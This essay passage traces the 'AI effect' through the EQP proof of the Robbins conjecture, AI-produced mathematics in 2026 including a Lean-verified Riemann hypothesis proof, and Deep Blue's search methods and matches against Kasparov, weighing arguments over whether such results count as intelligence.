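The letter w can stand for anything, so let it stand for "not(x or y) or not(x or not y)", which is everything inside the outermost "not" of the original equation. By the original equation, "not w" is then simply x. Putting this into the second copy gives a new equation:

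not(not(z or not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) or not(z or x)) = z

The program can combine this equation with the original, or with itself, to get more. But it soon has a great many equations, most of them long and useless.

McCune controlled the search in several ways. EQP ignored order and grouping when it compared two expressions. "x or y or z" can be written in 12 ways, and an expression with four terms in 120, so a program that treated these as different would waste much of its time on rearrangement. EQP also discarded any equation with a weight of more than 70, or roughly 70 symbols. It alternated between the lightest pair of equations available and the oldest, so that it favoured short equations but eventually reached the others. These are heuristics, since a limit of 70 could have excluded the only proof. Unlike the Logic Theorist, EQP worked forwards and used the goal only to check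 whether it had finished.

The successful search took about eight days on an IBM RS/6000 processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. EQP could not produce a proof detailed enough for a checking program, so McCune used its proof to guide an older Argonne program, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter treated commutativity and associativity as ordinary axioms, so it had to write out every rearrangement. A separate program then checked Otter's proof line by line. McCune had Winker's results checked in the same way.

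McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, published in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 1997, gives a simpler proof. It shows directly that every Robbins algebra meets Winker's second condition, so it does not need the third. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, every proof known in 2000, four years after EQP's, was based on EQP's.

People still deserve much of the credit, since Winker had found the targets and McCune had chosen the settings. But no person had found the last part of the proof in more than a decade of trying, and McCune did not know in advance how it would go.

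### Reasoning or search?

Kolata broke the story in the *New York Times* on 10 December 1996, under the headline "With Major Math Proof, Brute Computers Show Flash of Reasoning Power". She wrote that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Wos told her that the proof was a sign of "reasoning power". He considered it far more important than a computer beating a chess champion, because a chess program only has to choose a move.

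Kolata's remark about creativity describes the AI effect almost perfectly, though she does not seem to have meant it as a complaint. It is also questionable. If a mathematician had found the proof by writing out equations for years and discarding the long ones, people might well have called it heroic, but probably not creative. We usually call a proof creative because we suppose the person who found it saw something others had missed. That is a reasonable guess about a human proof, but we know how EQP's search went, and nothing in it corresponds to seeing why the theorem is true.

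EQP's proof was certainly reasoning in the logician's sense, since every step followed from earlier ones by a valid rule. It was also search, as McCune openly said in his account of the program. Anyone who dismisses it as "only search" needs to explain why that disqualifies it, since a person working on the Robbins problem would also try substitutions and abandon the ones that got too long. A better reason for reserve is that EQP worked only with equations. The Robbins problem can be stated in three equations, without any other mathematics, but EQP could not attempt problems in most other branches of the subject. The problem was therefore a poor proxy for mathematical ability in a machine.

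Not everyone outside Argonne dismissed the proof. On the day the article appeared, a mailing-list post titled *breakthrough in AI* stressed that the conjecture was not a "toy" problem, because many able mathematicians had worked on it. Its writer added, fairly, that the conjecture belonged to the fringe between mathematics and logic.

The clearest case of belittling a machine's work after the fact is in Kolata's article itself. She wrote that computers had proved conjectures before, but only easy ones. Argonne National Laboratory replied in its *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* that many of the earlier proofs had been quite difficult. Kolata may only have meant that they were easy compared with the Robbins proof. But readers would have got the impression that computers had done nothing hard in mathematics until that October, and the next reporter could have called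 the Robbins proof easy too.

EQP largely escaped the complaint of 1976 and 1991. Its proof was short enough to check by hand, and the program was designed for equations in general, not for this theorem. Mathesis Universalis (1997), a Polish journal, directed its readers to McCune's own comments on how his proof differed from that of the four colour theorem. McCune's proof was not beautiful, however, so Kolata's 1991 headline stood until 2026. That year the mathematician Jared Lichtman said that an OpenAI model's solution to a problem of Paul Erdős was from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. Lichtman was in a good position to judge, because he had proved a closely related conjecture after four years of work.

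### The flood of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that only a few years ago people were mocking AI models because they could not reliably multiply. By the middle of 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI interviewed the mathematician Daniel Litt, and one of the topics was whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and people had solved only one.

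AI solved two more before the end of the year. In May it disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October the company released 372 results at once, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

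*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the problems in the October release fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed on roughly nine out of ten. Each result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. Three of the proofs were withdrawn within days and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

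The website Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' first responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens found the results "almost unbelievable". They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Santens had thought such a proof "complete science fiction", which was a forecast rather than a standard for intelligence.

There was also opposition, much of it about matters other than intelligence. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thought this complaint untenable, because mathematical problems are there for anybody to solve. He imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those bizarre identities. One can object to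 a company's solving a problem and still think that solving it took intelligence, and the objection is, if anything, stronger if the solutions are good.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

A more specific objection to these results is that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all objects of some kind. A critic might suppose that a fast machine can find one by trying many candidates, but that proving a general truth takes deeper thought.

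Some evidence for this appeared in the summer of 2026. A few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Timothy Gowers, a 1998 Fields medalist, observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that nearly all of AI's most famous solutions were counterexamples. He gave four cases, including the first construction of a non-sofic group, a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. He also noted that the models could prove difficult theorems, and he predicted that his post would soon be out of date.

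It was out of date within two months. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results in October, or 21%. djbinder looked at AI results from many sources and found nearly the same share, about a fifth, among those for the 300 most-discussed problems. For human results over the past decade, the share was about a quarter. AI results were therefore, if anything, slightly less likely than human ones to be counterexamples, and djbinder found no support for the idea that AI specialises in them.

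Counting counterexamples requires judging which part of a problem was the interesting one, as Gowers explained with a theorem of Ivan Vinogradov's. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, so there is some number N beyond which there are no exceptions. His theorem could be called a counterexample to the claim that every N has an exception beyond it. That would be silly, because nearly all the work lies in proving the result for large odd numbers rather than in finding N, but the logical form of the statement doesn't show this. Two people might therefore count differently, though this would affect djbinder's comparison only if they were stricter with machines than with people.

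Gowers also doubted that the models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics because, given their speed, there would then be "much more of a flood of results". Such a flood came eight weeks later. It does not prove that the models are better at everything, and a system that fails on nine problems in ten clearly has limits, but it removes the reason he gave for his doubt.

The objection that AI results counted for less because they were counterexamples was a reasonable and testable hypothesis in July, but by December the evidence had gone against it. Repeating it now would be a factual mistake, and replacing it with a new reason why AI results do not count would be much closer to moving the goalposts. The objection was never very strong, since mathematicians admire a good counterexample and would have admired the first non-sofic group if a person had constructed it.

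### Old tricks and alien ones

Roman Sauer's reaction in October is a good answer to another remark common early in 2026, that AI only recombines known techniques. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory, and he had used it in a recent paper with Sabine Braun. He found the same trick and the same paper in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Although the solutions reused a known technique, Sauer called them "deeply creative". He remarked that mathematicians too are supposed to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again; if so, a definition of intelligence that excludes recombining known techniques would also exclude most mathematicians.

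The remark is also no longer true. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is too hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She texted him that the AI proof used "a completely new bizarre code", which was "some alien craziness" rather than any of the codes familiar to specialists. She thought the paper was horribly written and impossible to read without the help of AI, but that there was still a lot to learn from it.

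These two reasons for discounting a proof conflict, since a critic can hardly object that the same proof contains nothing new and is too strange to follow. Moshkovitz's complaint about the writing is serious, and it essentially repeats the complaint of 1976.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the demand for understanding

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected value. Many people regarded it as the most important open problem in mathematics.

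Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. By Alpöge's account, he set the direction: he chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogue for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". One of his examples involves Sergei Stepanov's older proof of a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times an expression is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the argument with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes up to X, an idea that Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

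Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he published a day after it went public, so he had reasons to be generous to the model. Only he and his colleagues know exactly who contributed what. The correctness of the proof, however, does not depend on anyone's word. He released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in it the next day. They had confirmed that:

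- the statement was the one already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof;
- the code compiled without errors, as dozens of people reported;
- the theorem it proved was exactly that statement;
- several independently written checking programs accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists many of the individual checks, which covered all 175,187 modules of the code.

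The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the four criteria for AI-generated proofs only nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). So a public standard existed before the proof appeared, and the people responsible for applying it did so without adding to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, was also consistent. He said that the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and he treated its proof as that sign. He added that before November one could still reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI was solving just happened to be easy for it. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

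Nobody had understood the proof by then. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that the written draft ran to 250,000 pages and that Alpöge thought it would be wrong to dump it on his colleagues. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said it would take time to digest, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Cutts compares mathematicians to astronomers who used to be their own telescopes and must now get used to a separate instrument. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, wants the profession to rethink which questions and answers it values, with people at the centre. This would change what mathematicians are rewarded for without requiring anyone to belittle the proof.

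In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and propose that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this definition, Alpöge and Claude have not proved the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede offered the definition after the machine had succeeded, and the article's introduction presents it as radical and new, so it looks like a plain case of moving the goalposts.

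The demand for insight has some merit. Mathematicians have made it since at least 1976, when they made it of two human mathematicians, Appel and Haken. De Toffoli and Duede also note that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, so mathematicians must have valued them for something besides perfect rigour. But making insight a condition for using the word "proof" is new, since earlier critics had only called proofs without it ugly or unsatisfying.

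Under that condition, if mathematicians manage to explain the Riemann argument in 2027, its 17 million lines will become a proof only then, though none of them will have changed. Nor does the condition exclude AI mathematics in general. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had unpacked the AI proof of that result, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". The definition also concerns what a proof does for its readers. A proof that nobody can follow may do little for mathematics, but its obscurity is no evidence that finding it took little intelligence.

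## Deep Blue: what chess was expected to show and how the machine won

Mathematicians could complain that a proof gave them no insight, but the rules of chess settle who has won, and the winner doesn't have to explain how. Expectations about chess machines were also unusually well recorded. For more than forty years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers and critics wrote down what they thought a strong chess machine would show, or why they thought nobody would build one.

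### What people said in advance

Claude Shannon, who later helped propose the Dartmouth project, foresaw the AI effect in his 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He wrote that people generally consider thinking necessary for skilful chess. A machine that played well would therefore force them either to accept that thinking can be mechanised or "to further restrict our concept of thinking", though he did not say which they should do.

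Newell, Shaw and Simon came closer to setting a standard in 1958, when they wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They hedged the claim with the word "seem". They also thought chess was too large for exhaustive search, so they probably had in mind a machine that chose which moves to examine, roughly as a person does.

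Simon had already predicted, in a 1957 talk, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted this prediction at the start of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and compared it with the results so far. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had played a handful of poor games and in October 1960 had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before Simon's deadline.

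Dreyfus also had an argument about why progress had stopped. It began with Newell and Simon's recording of a player thinking aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working-through "counting out". Counting out is search, and Simon believed that zeroing in was too, guided by heuristics that the player was unaware of. Dreyfus disagreed for two reasons. First, Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions before moving, which leaves few to spare for finding the rook by checking one piece after another. Second, if people could search thousands of positions unconsciously, they would have no reason to stop at the rook and continue slowly and consciously, when they could wait for the best move to come to mind. Dreyfus thought that cues from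 all over the board direct a player's attention without the player attending to them, much as people notice a ticking clock only when it stops.

Dreyfus concluded that programs succeed at games, or parts of games, where they can count out the possibilities, and fail where a player needs a sense of the whole board to keep the possibilities from multiplying. This was a theory of how people play and a forecast about machines, not a standard for intelligence. Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, which Dreyfus explained by saying that checkers was small enough to count out. He would presumably have explained a chess program's success in the same way. He also mocked the idea that every improvement counts as progress towards human intelligence, since by that reasoning the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

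### Dreyfus plays Mac Hack

In 1967 Dreyfus agreed to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, wrote in a long and furious memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), that the machine had "effortlessly defeated" Dreyfus, but Simon told McCorduck that the game had been a cliffhanger between two weak players. The moves survive, and after Dreyfus died, a blogger who could find no commentary on them wrote *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017).

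Dreyfus described the loss in a 1972 book, later reissued as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He called himself "a rank amateur", and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the admission a little graceless. By then people were saying that his own loss had disproved his prediction. Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* said that Dreyfus had claimed no computer would ever play even amateur chess, and *MacHack Attack*, an article on chess.com, says he claimed that no program could beat a ten-year-old. He made neither claim in 1965. As he pointed out in a note to the book, his sentence about amateur chess described the programs of the time, and it was accurate.

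Dreyfus never said that a computer could not beat an amateur, but he clearly expected programs to remain far below the masters, and he was wrong. In the same book he wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have stopped improving, and that the limitations of digital computers made this "just what one would expect". He also quoted the psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot, who in 1964 did not have "much hope for substantial improvement".

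Papert pointed out in 1968 that Dreyfus had asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a given computer could play. Even if the early machines were too small for the task, one could still ask about a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity. Dreyfus had instead drawn conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade".

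Papert also distinguished the question of whether anyone could build a mechanical chess champion from the question of whether such a machine would resemble people in its inner experience, which people later conflated. He complained that discussions slid easily from the first to the second, and he warned against assuming that a machine must reach a result the way our own minds seem to. Papert was a prominent defender of AI, and he said this 29 years before Kasparov lost, so people who said in 1997 that a chess champion need not be like us were not necessarily making up an excuse.

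### Hofstadter's prediction

Hofstadter took the opposite view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. There might be programs that could, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

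This is the clearest statement of chess as a proxy task from before the match. Hofstadter claimed that a machine could not get to the top of chess without the abilities that people use for everything else. A single unbeatable program that could only play chess would be enough to refute it. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he acknowledged that hindsight might be deceiving him. Hofstadter later changed his mind about chess.

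### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue began as a student project that Feng-hsiung Hsu started at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. The project's successor, Deep Thought, became the first machine of grandmaster strength in 1988. Hsu's slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* give both dates. IBM took over the project in 1989. Hsu was an engineer who said he had known "close to nothing" about chess, and he planned to build chips that searched much faster than any general-purpose computer could. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the finished machine.

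Like nearly all chess programs, Deep Blue searched a game tree. The root of the tree is the current position. Branches lead from it to each position the machine can reach in one move, and from each of those to every position the opponent can reach in reply. Each level of the tree is one player's turn, which chess programmers call a half-move. The tree soon becomes far too big to follow to the end of the game, so the machine stops at some point and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function.

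Deep Blue's evaluation function essentially added up the values of a position's features. The chips could recognise about 8,000 features, from a knight on a particular square to complicated patterns of pawns, and each one raised or lowered the score. Some values changed with the material left on the board. An exposed king, for instance, matters much more while the opponent still has a queen.

The machine then worked backwards from these scores. The calculation assumed that Deep Blue would choose the move with the highest score on its own turns, and that the opponent would choose the move worst for Deep Blue. Repeating this up the tree gave a score for each move available on the real board, and Deep Blue played the one with the highest score.

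Alpha-beta pruning saves most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the machine has found that its first candidate move leads to a level game at worst. It turns to a second candidate, and the first reply it examines wins a knight for the opponent. The machine can skip the other replies, perhaps 34 of them, because the opponent can choose the one that wins the knight. The second candidate is therefore already worse than the first, and how much worse doesn't matter.

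### What pruning saves

A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. To look 12 half-moves ahead, or six moves by each side, a machine that examined everything would have to evaluate

35¹² ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸ final positions.

At 200 million positions a second this would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds, which is more than 500 years.

With perfect pruning, the machine has to prove only two things about its best move. The first is that the move achieves at least a certain score. For this it must consider every reply by the opponent, but only one good answer of its own to each. Only the opponent's six half-moves multiply the possibilities, which gives 35⁶ final positions, or about 1.8 billion. The second is that no other move achieves more. Now it must consider all its own moves but only one good reply to each, which gives another 35⁶. One final position belongs to both proofs, so the total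 is

2 × 35⁶ − 1 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁹ final positions.

At the same speed, this takes about 18 seconds.

Real pruning falls short of this ideal because the saving depends on examining the best move first. A program that examined the moves in the worst order would save nothing. The program cannot identify the best move before searching, so it orders the moves by rough rules, such as trying captures early or starting with the move that scored best in a shallower search.

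Deep Blue's figures give some idea of the shortfall. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes, the usual time for a move. That is six times the ideal number for 12 half-moves, roughly the average depth Campbell and colleagues reported for three-minute searches. Some of the extra work was deliberate, because the machine followed certain lines much further. Without pruning, it could have completed only six half-moves in the same time.

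Faster hardware alone would have been a poor substitute. A machine that examines every possible move must be 35 times faster to look one half-move further ahead, so a thousandfold increase in speed gains it less than two half-moves.

Dreyfus had objected in 1965 that every known heuristic for chess either discarded some possibly good moves or let the possibilities grow exponentially. Alpha-beta pruning discards only moves that cannot affect the result. The possibilities still grow exponentially, but at best the pruning halves the exponent, and by 1997 that was enough. The idea was old by then. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page credits it to Newell and Simon, and independently to McCarthy, Samuel and the Soviet mathematician Alexander Brudno. Simon had helped invent a technique that was one of the main reasons his forecast came true, thirty years late.

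### Forcing lines and special chips

A search that stops every line of play at the same depth makes silly mistakes. If the last half-move is a queen taking a pawn, the evaluation function may count the pawn as won, even though the opponent's next move would take the queen. Deep Blue therefore searched such positions further, until the exchange of captures was over.

Deep Blue also looked further along forcing lines, in which one side has few sensible replies, such as when a check leaves the king a single safe square. The program gave a line credit for such moves and searched it more deeply once the credit reached a set amount. Similarly, good human players may look only two or three moves ahead in a quiet position but calculate a long series of checks to the end.

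The 1997 machine was an IBM RS/6000 SP computer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. One processor searched the first few levels of the game tree and handed the resulting positions to the others. They searched a few more levels and passed their positions to the chips, which generated moves, searched the last levels and evaluated the results entirely in hardware.

The 480 chips could in principle have examined about a billion positions a second, but the actual speed ranged from about 100 million in sharp positions to about 200 million in quiet ones. It is difficult to keep so many chips busy with useful work. With alpha-beta pruning, one part of the search often shows that another part is unnecessary, so a machine that does both at once wastes some effort.

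| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second, each chip | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
| Features in the evaluation function | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Score against Kasparov | lost 2–4 | won 3½–2½ |

### What the grandmasters contributed

The number of chips more than doubled between the two matches. But according to Campbell and colleagues, the team decided after the 1996 match that the machine already searched well enough, and spent most of the following year designing, testing and tuning the evaluation function. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin played practice games against the machine. When he or Kasparov exposed something it misjudged, the engineers tried to add a feature to correct it. They set most of the features' values by hand.

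Deep Blue played the first moves of a game from an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Benjamin compiled most of it, with help from the grandmasters Nick de Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas. They chose openings that suited the machine, which checked the positions in overnight runs. When a game left the book, the program could use a summary of 700,000 earlier games, and it gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often played successfully.

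For the endgame, Deep Blue had databases of every position with five or fewer pieces and some with six. They listed the correct result for each position, so the machine did not have to search for it. Campbell and colleagues thought the databases were not critical against Kasparov, since only one game of the 1997 match came close to needing them.

Deep Blue skipped nearly all of the tree and judged the rest with knowledge that people had put in, so the popular picture of a machine that simply calculated everything is wrong. But it had not acquired this knowledge by itself, as Samuel's checkers program had partly done, and it could use it only for chess. It also examined more positions in a millionth of a second than a person considers before a move, so it did not zero in the way Dreyfus thought people did.

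### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first that a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under normal tournament conditions. Kasparov won the second game, drew the next two, and won the last two to take the match 4–2.

The rematch was in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, then resigned the second in a position where analysts soon found what looked like a draw. The next three games were drawn, leaving the match tied before the sixth and final game. Kasparov lost it in 19 moves, after Deep Blue gave up a knight on the eighth move to expose his king.

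The sacrifice, the most famous move of the match's last game, came from the opening book and not from the search. Human grandmasters had chosen it, and Illescas said in a 2009 interview that the team had entered it that morning. The machine still had to play the attack that followed, which it did well.

The result did not quite refute Hofstadter by itself. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, which did not show that it could beat every player, and over the two matches together Kasparov scored 6½ points to its 5½. IBM did not give him a third match. Other programs settled the question, soon becoming stronger than Deep Blue on much cheaper machines. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program that could play chess but not talk about poetry, ran on an ordinary personal computer and beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 points to 2 without losing a game.

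## The reaction to Deep Blue and the argument that brute force is not intelligence

Hofstadter gave up his prediction before Kasparov or Kramnik lost their matches. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won one game but Kasparov had won the match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." The Spokesman-Review in Spokane also ran the article, under the title *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Hofstadter added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

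Hofstadter's change of mind is one of the best-documented examples of the AI effect. He published his standard in 1979, and after machines came close to meeting it in the following years, he withdrew it and explained why. He had believed that only general intelligence could produce such play, and he had good reason to drop that belief once a machine that did nothing but chess showed him another route. But he also came to think less of chess itself. He had once ranked it with music and literature as a creative pursuit, and now he thought it less lofty because it lacked their emotional depth. Deep Blue's games are no evidence for that, because if chess lacks joy and resignation, it already lacked them in 1979.

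The same article quoted Simon, who was willing to call Deep Blue's play thinking. He admitted that he had expected machines to match people through selective search rather than brute force. Still, Deep Blue combined the two, as he believed people do, though in different proportions. The philosopher John Searle called this baloney. He said chess is mathematically trivial because nothing is hidden and every position has a best move, so a machine that beats us at it matters no more than a pocket calculator. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited.

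After the 1997 match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same image of wings to argue the opposite. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), the longer original of his 14 May article in the *New York Times*, compares people who deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess to people who deny that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. Hofstadter had used flying to stand for playing good chess and flapping for thinking, whereas McDermott used flying to stand for thinking and flapping for the human way of doing it. The comparison works equally well both ways, so it can't show who was right. The two men disagreed mainly about whether "thinking" means a result or one way of reaching it, and hardly at all about the machine.

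A year earlier, McDermott had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He thought Deep Blue was too narrow to deserve much credit, since it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won, but he still considered it a "little bit" intelligent.

### IBM's denial and McCarthy's complaint

IBM itself gave Deep Blue less credit than McDermott did. In the FAQ on its match website, the company answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. McCarty (1997), in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, copied the reply to a mailing list of humanities scholars. IBM explained that earlier programs had tried to mimic human thinking without much success, and that Deep Blue relied on computing power instead. It rated the machine as less intelligent than the stupidest person.

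McCarty posted this on 10 May, the day before the last game, so IBM was not playing down a victory. The AI researcher Richard Korf was still annoyed. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Korf (1997) pointed out that IBM had treated AI as the imitation of human thought, although the field had always been broader. Deep Blue's main method was alpha-beta search with a heuristic evaluation function, which Korf argued deserves the name AI if any technique does. He suspected that IBM regarded the matches as marketing and avoided the AI label because it had acquired a bad reputation, partly through the field's own broken promises, including a computer chess champion within ten years, which Deep Blue delivered late.

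IBM's answer was about what to call a technique, so it is weak evidence of anyone's idea of intelligence. The company also boasted about the machine in other terms, promising in the same reply that systems like Deep Blue would help with problems such as scheduling an airline's 570 planes.

McCarthy (1997) raised a different objection in *AI as Sport*, his review of a book on computer chess for *Science*. He recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

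McCarthy (1989) had complained years before Deep Blue's victory, in a draft dedicated to Kronrod's memory, that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business. He was disappointed that researchers had learned so little from such a strong machine about how to build the next one. He was not claiming that Deep Blue played poorly or that chess takes no thought.

### What Kasparov thought he was playing

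Kasparov at first credited Deep Blue with more intelligence than its makers did. In the first game of their 1996 match, it gave up a pawn for no obvious return, as he might have done himself. In "The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence", an article for *Time*, Kasparov wrote that he could feel and even smell a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later learned that the machine's calculations had included winning the pawn back six moves later, so it had not really sacrificed anything. This reassured him, but he left open whether the move was intelligent, given that he would have chosen it for quite different reasons.

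Kasparov's match against Deep Blue resembled Turing's experiment with the paper machine. Turing had wanted a weak player to play against the machine, but Kasparov, the best player in the world, also imagined a mind behind the moves.

In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was losing and could have held out for a while with one rook move, but a bug made it play another that lost at once. A writer in the chess forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* quotes Hsu's book on the project, which says that the same bug had cost a smaller version of the machine a pawn in a training match. Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, fixed it that night.

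Murray Campbell, another of Deep Blue's builders, later suggested that Kasparov had mistaken the blunder for a deep move. The statistician Nate Silver popularized the theory in a 2012 book, and Foo (2014) asked both sides about it for the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up trying to find the logic of the move. He thought that Kasparov came to overrate the machine and so missed the draw in the second game. Kasparov replied through his aide Mig Greengard that this was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on him.

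Kasparov did overrate the machine in the second game. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, he wrote that he had resigned because he trusted its calculations and did not think it could have missed such an escape. But Deep Blue had played excellently all game, which is enough to explain his trust, so Campbell's theory that the bug caused it is plausible but unproven.

Deep Blue's 37th move shook Kasparov most. He expected any computer to play a queen move that seemed to win a pawn, but Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move instead. In *Time* he credited it with "a very human sense of danger". Chabris reported at the time, in *Brave New Chess World*, that when somebody asked Kasparov after the third game whether he suspected human intervention, he compared the affair to Diego Maradona's 1986 goal against England, which Maradona scored with his hand and attributed to the hand of God. In August Kasparov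 told a press conference in Croatia that four grandmasters had interfered in the match, according to the news agency Hina.

The machine's log shows that Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which Kasparov took for a sense of danger, after searching one level deeper. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt posted the relevant part of the log in the forum thread. Deep Blue first ranked the queen move highest, scoring it at slightly more than half a pawn in its favour. At the next level, that score dropped to about a third of a pawn and the bishop move came out slightly ahead. Deep Blue played the bishop after a little over three minutes. Hyatt ran the position on his own program, Crafty, which also began with the queen move and switched to the bishop within half a minute.

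Chabris reported that nearly all independent observers and the match's appeals committee rejected the suspicion of cheating. Kasparov eventually rejected it too. In a passage of his memoir quoted in Schaeffer's *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (2017), he says that after twenty years of soul-searching, his answer to whether there was cheating is "no".

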